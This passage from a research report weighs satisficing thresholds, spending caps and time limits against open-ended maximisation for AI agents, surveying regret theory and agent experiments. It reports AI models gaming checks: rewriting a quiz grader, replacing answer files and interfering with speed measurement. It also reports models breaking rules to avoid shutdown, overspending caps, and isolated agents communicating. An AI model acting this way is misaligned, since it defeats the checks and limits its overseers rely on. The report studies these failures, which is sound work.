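An agent's total loss can stay finite when measured against the threshold but grow without limit when measured against the best option. Michel and colleagues tested 20 options with average rewards from 0 to 0.95 and set the threshold at 0.8, which four options met. An agent that settles on the 0.8 option loses nothing against the threshold, but on average it gets 0.15 less per choice than it would from the best option, or 150,000 less over a million choices. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) therefore compares satisficing and optimising methods by ordinary regret, which measures loss against the best option.

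The saving also depends on the best option exceeding the threshold by a clear margin. If no option reaches the threshold, the loss grows with every choice, and an algorithm can do no better than look for the best option. If the best option only just exceeds the threshold, confirming that it does takes many trials. Feng and colleagues proved that, with a finite number of options, the loss can grow in inverse proportion to the margin. Their method also works for some problems with a continuous range of options, such as prices.

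The advantage can disappear if average rewards change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, proved that if they change even once, at a time the agent doesn't know, its loss against the threshold must in general again grow with the logarithm of the number of choices it makes. An agent that has settled on one supplier has to keep checking whether that supplier is still good enough. The loss can stay finite if one option is always above the threshold and no option ever falls from above it to below it.

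A user can combine a threshold with a spending cap, but the agent then needs a reserve. If it has $10,000 for 100 purchases that vary randomly around an average cost of $100, it will run out of money before the end about half the time. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) describes an algorithm that holds back part of the budget to prevent this. The paper proves that the algorithm's loss against the threshold stays finite if some mix of options beats the threshold and fits the budget on average.

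### Finding where a threshold is affordable

A threshold is worth using when the chance of success it gives up is worth less than the money and time it saves and the harm it avoids. In the sensor market, plan D's extra certainty justified its price only for deliveries worth more than about $532,000, and counting the harm to other buyers would raise that figure.

To measure how much a threshold gives up on real tasks, researchers could run the same kind of comparison as for spending caps, testing thresholds of 90%, 95% and 99% against an instruction to maximise the probability of success. They would need to count successes on fresh trials instead of relying on the agent's estimates, and to record how much harm each failure did and whether failures tended to happen together. Varying the number of steps would show how quickly the loss grows on longer projects. Counting the jobs the agent declined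 would show how many good plans users lose by demanding proof.

Researchers could test an agent's 95% ratings by checking how many projects with that rating succeeded. They would need many different projects, because a one-off research project can't be repeated to see how often it succeeds. If the ratings were accurate and the projects independent, about 20 of 400 would fail. Forty failures would be strong evidence that the agent overrates its plans, and that users who ask for a 95% chance of success are getting about 90%.

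## Whether language models keep to bounds, and what performance they lose

The losses worked out so far assume that the agent obeys its cap or threshold, but a language model may not. Unless software enforces the bound, it is only a sentence in the model's prompt, and the model may lose track of it or give it lower priority than finishing the job. An agent that ignores a $10,000 cap performs as well as it would without one and is no safer.

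### Keeping a level near a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether models respect targets over long runs, using four very simple simulations and two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At every step, the model received the current numbers, its latest rewards and the full history of the run, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model did ten 100-step runs of each simulation.

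| Simulation | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | Take food from a stock that regrows faster when it is fuller | GPT-4o mini tended to take too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One level | Keep one level near a target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two levels | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models often drove one level far above its target |
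| Two totals | Divide up to ten units a step between two goals, each of which pays less the more it has received | Both models often gave nearly everything to one goal |

In the two-level simulation, each level had a target of 100. Consuming a unit of a resource raised its level by one and earned the model one point, while random changes moved both levels up and down. The model lost no points for a level within ten units of its target. For a level further away, it lost ten points per step for every unit between the level and the target, so a level of 115 reduced its score by 150 points a step.

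The models often managed this for dozens of steps before they drifted. Three of GPT-4o mini's runs went as follows.

| When the drift began | What the model then consumed | Distance above target at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 8, and almost without a break from step 31 | Five units more each time | 10,978 |
| Step 42 | Mostly three to ten units a step | 227 |
| Step 67 | Mostly five units a step | 131 |

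The model was not maximising its rewards, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser and the levels did rise without limit. On step 99 of the first run, it consumed 325 units, which earned it 325 points and lost it almost 110,000. A maximiser would have stopped consuming at once. The regular increases of five look more like a model continuing the pattern of its own earlier answers.

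Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. Models may be copying their own earlier actions, or falling back on maximising when they are unsure. Training may also have taught them to add their goals together, so that plenty of one makes up for a lack of another, or long repetitive tasks may disturb their internal state. These explanations call for different remedies. If a model is copying its earlier actions, hiding the history might be enough, since the tasks did not require it. If it falls back on maximising when unsure, a target in the prompt will tend to fail on unfamiliar work, where users most need it.

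Claude 3.5 Haiku also lost points by neglecting one of its goals. In one run of the two-totals simulation, it gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its harvests earned about 254 points over the whole run, whereas an even split would have earned about 337, and the penalty for imbalance reached 460 points on the last step alone. Adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that balance was beneficial improved results, but some runs still failed.

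Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for failures by reading the logs and did not report an overall failure rate. Some runs went well from start to finish. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta discuss the same experiments in a LessWrong post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. They explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the drift starts at a different step in each run and may affect either goal. They add that a model that has drifted usually doesn't recover. They also cite Vending-Bench, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, and the failures did not coincide with the model's context window filling up.

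The two BioBlue models are far weaker than models of late 2026, and they had to answer with bare numbers, which left them no space to reason. The prompts also gave them an open-ended instruction, to "optimise for the best rewards", and the targets appeared only in the scoring. The experiments therefore show that a model can understand a target and later stop following it, but they don't show how often a current agent would break an instruction such as "make 1,000 and stop".

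### Changing the wording of the goal

To test whether adding a bound to an objective improves a model's behaviour, researchers would change the objective's wording, for example from "maximise sales" to "reach $10,000 in sales", and keep the task, the model and the stakes the same. No published experiment appears to do exactly this. Several are similar but also change something else.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, tested ten models in 16 scenarios where being useful conflicted with acting ethically. In some scenarios the model could avoid shutdown by breaking the rules, and in others it could serve its user by harming the public. The model had three acceptable tools and three harmful ones, and one tool of each kind ended the task. A run counted as misaligned if the model ended the task with the harmful tool. Over 400 runs per model, misalignment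 rates ranged from about 22% to 98%.

Wang and colleagues then varied the prompt.

| Version of the prompt | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|
| Explicit goal, the starting point | 70.3% |
| Implicit goal | 44.2% |
| Utilitarian ethics | 98.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 92.9% |
| Rule-based ethics | 65.6% |
| The agent is responsible for the outcome | 57.6% |
| The user is responsible for the outcome | 76.9% |

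An implicit goal is vaguer than an explicit one, but it isn't bounded. A spending cap such as "under $10,000" is very explicit, so if explicitness itself makes models more ruthless, adding a bound could have the same effect.

Virtue ethics, which asks how a good person would act, had almost the same effect as utilitarianism, which aims to maximise overall benefit. Since virtue ethics doesn't maximise anything, the utilitarian result is weak evidence against open-ended wording. Wang and colleagues suggest that abstract principles do little without concrete constraints. We can also infer little about everyday work from the rates, because a program wrote the scenarios and revised them until the conflict was sharp.

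*CoffeeBench* (2026) gives both a maximising instruction and a target to agents running businesses in a simulated coffee market. When the agents were told only to maximise net income, the researchers saw no misconduct, and no agent traded with or messaged its rival roaster. The researchers then set a target of either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in net income, and told the agents they would be replaced if they missed it.

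The two prompts differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a bound. The second adds a threat, and both targets are higher than any model had reached in a 30-day run without a target. An agent that can't reach its target has no point at which to stop, so in practice the target works like an open-ended objective. Even so, the good behaviour under the first prompt shows that "maximise" does not always lead a current model to cheat.

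An unreachable target can also lead a model to break an explicit rule. Ivanov (2025), in *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, asked seven models to answer five quiz questions correctly. The questions were about invented facts and offered answers A to D, but the program accepted only F. The prompt forbade cheating and warned the models that they were under surveillance. Each model tried 25 times.

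OpenAI's o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 runs and succeeded in three. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in most of its runs, o3 in four and Gemini 2.5 Flash in one. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 never tried. In some runs, a model found the accepted answers but reported that the quiz was impossible instead of using them.

The goal was already bounded, since five correct answers would have completed the task. But no honest plan could reach it, and an agent with a threshold should report failure in that case. Five of the seven models seldom or never tried to cheat, while o4-mini nearly always did. Ivanov notes that the task looked like a test and that the answer file made cheating unusually easy, so the models might act differently in real work.

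Benchmarks of rule-breaking under business targets give similarly mixed results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios, each with one version that ordered the agent to achieve a result and another that pressured it to do so. Depending on the model, agents broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, and most models did so in at least 25%. Some later judged their own actions unethical. A model that knowingly breaks a law to hit a target may also exceed a spending cap to hit one.

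### Limits in the prompt and limits in software

A user can write a cap into the prompt or have software enforce it, for example with a payment system that declines any purchase that would exceed the cap. An agent has to remember and apply a cap written in the prompt at every step, while a cap enforced by software works even if the agent forgets it.

*EAIR* (2026) shows that agents can easily exceed a stated cap without any one of them doing anything forbidden. Its team of agents could pay compensation to customers, with a cap of $40 for the quarter. An agent could approve up to $20 without asking anyone, so three payments of $15 were enough to break the cap. The team broke it in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, every payment followed the rules for individual payments.

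The agents had access to the cap but didn't apply it to the next payment. Teams under mild pressure to meet performance targets spent $62.83 on average, and teams under strong pressure spent $71.96. Individually permitted payments took the team over the cap in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra spending under strong pressure didn't raise the success rate on service targets, which was 7.3% at both levels. As with the share trader that built a program from ordinary trades, limiting each payment did not limit total spending.

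Models can also overspend when they work alone. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave models a budget and charged them for each tool call. With a budget of $100 and a price of $30 per call, for example, a model could afford three calls. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but still systematically exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept to it most closely, while Gemma and another version of Qwen3-30B often exceeded it even at prices above $50 per call. The researchers therefore also tested a policy that itself limits the number of calls.

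Showing an agent how much of its budget remains can help it use that budget better. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that web search agents soon stopped improving when they were only given more tool calls. With the Budget Tracker, a small add-on that kept showing them their remaining budget, they improved further as the budget grew. A user who tests a larger cap without a tracker may therefore wrongly conclude that a larger budget doesn't help.

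Letting a model choose its own limits can also be risky. Pihlakas and colleagues cite simulated slot machine experiments by Seungpil Lee and colleagues, in which models went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own targets and bet sizes.

Models can sometimes get around the software that enforces a bound. Ivanov's quiz ran in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, while a second program checked for violations. Even so, o3 once rewrote the quiz program to accept any answer, and o4-mini twice replaced the file of correct answers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found in August that many had been communicating.

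Spending caps and time limits are also easier to enforce than probability thresholds. A payment system can add up an agent's spending and decline a purchase that would exceed the cap, and a timer can end a run. A plan's probability of success can't be measured directly in this way. The closest equivalent is a separate test that a plan must pass before the agent may carry it out, like the one in Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian algorithms. Such a test needs data about similar plans.

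### What a threshold on harmlessness costs

When software enforces a bound, researchers can measure how much the bound reduces performance without checking whether the model obeyed it. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), applies a harmlessness threshold while a model is writing. It aims for the most helpful answer that meets the threshold, rather than the most harmless answer.

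A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. SITAlign changes those probabilities by solving this problem:

maximise E[Q₁(s, z)] − β₁ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

subject to E[Q₂(s, z)] ≥ β₂.

Here, s is the text so far and z is the next token. Q₁ predicts how helpful the finished answer will be if the model continues with z, and Q₂ predicts how harmless it will be. The original probabilities are π₀ and the new ones are π. KL measures how far apart they are, and β₁ sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. The threshold is β₂, and users can add further thresholds for other qualities.

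The solution multiplies each token's original probability by

exp((Q₁ + λQ₂) / β₁)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The weight λ is the threshold's shadow price. It is zero when the answer would be harmless enough anyway, in which case the threshold costs nothing. Calculating λ exactly would take too long while the model is writing, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

To choose a threshold, the researchers generated answers with a small open model, Zephyr-7B-β, and used a second model to score their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 classified over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher as harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12.

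SITAlign's constraint applies to the average predicted score, so it does not guarantee that 90% of answers will be harmless. Half the answers could score −2 and the other half −22, and the average would still meet the limit of −12. A user who wants nearly every answer to pass would need to limit the share of answers that score below −12, as a chance constraint does.

The paper's best-known result is that SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, a rival method. The win-tie rate is how often GPT-4 judged a method's answer to be at least as good as a baseline model's. But MOD also trades helpfulness for harmlessness, because it maximises a weighted sum of the two, and it scored higher than SITAlign on harmlessness. The result therefore shows that using a threshold can lose less helpfulness than using a particular set of weights, but it does not show that a threshold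 gives more helpful answers than having no constraint.

Researchers could isolate the threshold's effect on performance by running SITAlign with λ fixed at zero and comparing the answers. The paper's helpfulness-only policy uses an older method of choosing tokens, so a comparison with it would mix the effect of the threshold with the effect of the method. The paper's test of several thresholds is more informative. As the researchers raised the threshold, the answers became less helpful and, at first, slightly more harmless, but the gain in harmlessness soon levelled off. Setting the threshold too high therefore reduces helpfulness and adds almost no safety.

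The paper illustrates the method's aim with an example in which someone asks which tools they would need to dismember a body. The policy that pursues only helpfulness lists a saw, a knife and a shovel. MOD refuses. SITAlign also refuses, but suggests asking a funeral director about legal ways to deal with human remains.

### A threshold that rarely matters in ordinary work

SafeThink, a later method by some of the same researchers, does have an unconstrained comparison. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which works on models that reason in writing about images and text before they answer. A second model gives each reasoning step a safety score from −1 to 1. If a step scores below 0, SafeThink discards it, adds the phrase "Wait, think safely" and lets the model try again. It leaves all other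 steps unchanged.

The tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content, and measured reasoning with MathVista, a set of math problems that include images. The comparison below averages results over five models. ZeroThink and LessThink cut the reasoning short, and ZS-SafePath starts it with a fixed safety phrase.

| Method | Successful attacks | Reasoning accuracy |
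|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.01% | 63.51% |
| ZeroThink | 31.09% | 54.41% |
| LessThink | 31.78% | 52.98% |
| ZS-SafePath | 31.75% | 60.86% |
| SafeThink | 5.30% | 63.46% |

SafeThink reduced accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points and added about 0.3 seconds to an average response time of 7.6 seconds. But the accuracy test contained ordinary mathematical problems, which should seldom produce an unsafe step, so the limit had little chance to lower accuracy. The loss could be larger on legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as computer security research, where the safety model might reject useful steps.

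Ghosal and colleagues also found that, under attack, models produced so few safe steps that even the best of 20 attempts stayed below the threshold. With the added phrase, two attempts could be enough to reach it. A designer who relies on a threshold alone therefore needs a source of acceptable options, just as a quantilizer needs a trusted source that includes good plans.

The size of the safety gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four collections of attacks used in their tests. Attackers who know about the phrase, or who use a different approach, might succeed more often.

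### What a time limit costs

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) plots performance against time. An agent gets a language model, one powerful graphics processor and two hours to make the model answer requests as fast as possible. The model must keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. In one case, the original got 128 right, so the faster version needed 122. Separate software enforces the time and accuracy limits, and another AI checks for cheating.

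The researchers ran 15 agents three times on each of four versions of the task. Of the 180 runs, 117 passed every check. Another 23 fell below the accuracy threshold, and 11 did not complete the accuracy test. The checker flagged 11 for cheating, and the remaining 18 ended without a working system. A failed run counted as a speed of 1×, meaning no improvement.

The researchers also varied the time limit for three of the agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slowly, from 1.05× after one hour to 1.35× after eight. The two stronger agents soon stopped improving.

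| Time limit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.92× | 2.42× |
| 2 hours | 2.96× | 3.37× |
| 4 hours | 2.92× | 3.31× |
| 8 hours | 2.81× | 3.24× |

Cutting the limit from eight hours to two would not have hurt these agents' performance, but a one-hour limit would have reduced their speed by about a quarter to a third. The small decline after two hours may be chance, since the standard error at two hours is about 1× for both agents. The researchers attribute it partly to a rise in failed runs, some of which involved cheating. With more time, an agent has more chances to damage a system that already works.

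The agents were told to keep improving the system until time ran out, and many would have done better to stop earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average speedup of 3.89×, but would have reached 7.77× if it had kept the best working version from each run. For GPT-5.5, the corresponding figures were 4.22× and 6.81×. A bounded instruction, such as "reach 5× and then leave the system alone", might have prevented some of this loss.

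Stopping at the first version that works would be too early, though. The typical run tried only one set of non-default settings for the software that most agents chose. A simple automatic search with the same two hours reached 11.53×, while the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 8.08×. Because the agents were poor maximisers, a bound had little optimisation to prevent. A better agent might use the extra six hours to build a much faster system, and the two-hour limit would then sacrifice that gain.

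The wording of the instructions made a larger difference than extra time. In a second prompt, the researchers told agents to measure the starting speed, change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checks. Claude Opus 4.7 then passed 11 of 12 runs instead of five, and its average speed rose from 2.25× to 8.61×. GPT-5.4 improved only from 5.08× to 5.51×. An agent under an enforced deadline needs some plan for finishing in time, or it may run out of time with the work half done.

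The accuracy threshold didn't prevent agents from gaming the open-ended speed score. One GPT-5.3 Codex run was recorded at 118 million tokens per second after the agent interfered with the measurement. That version answered exactly 122 questions correctly, the minimum needed to meet the threshold.

The researchers also varied the required accuracy. The agents' ranking was the same at every threshold they tried up to 95%, and at 97% no agent moved by more than one place. But a stricter threshold could reduce the speed every agent achieves without changing the ranking. Measuring that loss would require telling the same agents from the start to keep 90%, 95% or 99% of the system's accuracy, then comparing how fast they make it.

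### An experiment that would measure both

One experiment could test whether agents keep to a cap and how much performance they lose under it. Researchers would take purchasing tasks for which they know the cheapest honest plan, as in CostBench, and add a cheaper plan that involves a lie. Each model would do every task under four conditions.

| Instruction | What the payment software does |
|---|---|
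| "As cheaply as possible" | Allows any payment |
| "As cheaply as possible" | Declines payments beyond $10,000 in total |
| "For under $10,000" | Allows any payment |
| "For under $10,000" | Declines payments beyond $10,000 in total |

Researchers could isolate the effect of the wording by comparing the two instructions under the same software, then compare the two kinds of software to see how much enforcement adds. The rest of the prompt, including any threats or rewards, has to stay the same. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) tests explicit limits, including budgets, under low and high pressure, and the researchers running this comparison could add pressure as a separate variable in the same way.

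In most tasks, an honest plan should fit comfortably under the cap. In a smaller group, every honest plan should cost more than the $10,000 cap, so that an honest agent has to report failure. Some runs should contain 100 purchases in a row under a single total cap, because the models in BioBlue often drifted only after dozens of good steps. Half of these long runs could hide the agent's earlier choices from it, to test whether it copies them.

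For each run, the researchers would record whether the agent succeeded, what it spent, whether it lied and whether it tried to get around the payment software. They would also record what it did after finding an acceptable plan, and any instructions it gave to other agents. If one wording leads to lies in 20% of runs and the other in 10%, they would need about 200 runs with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *EAIR* had 30 runs at each level of pressure.

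Suppose agents told to buy "as cheaply as possible" spend $8,000 on average and lie in 20% of runs, while agents told to stay under $10,000 spend $8,600 and lie in 10%. The cap then costs an extra $600 a run and prevents one lie in every ten runs, or $6,000 for each lie prevented. A company would save money by using the cap only if it loses more than $6,000, on average, each time its agent lies.
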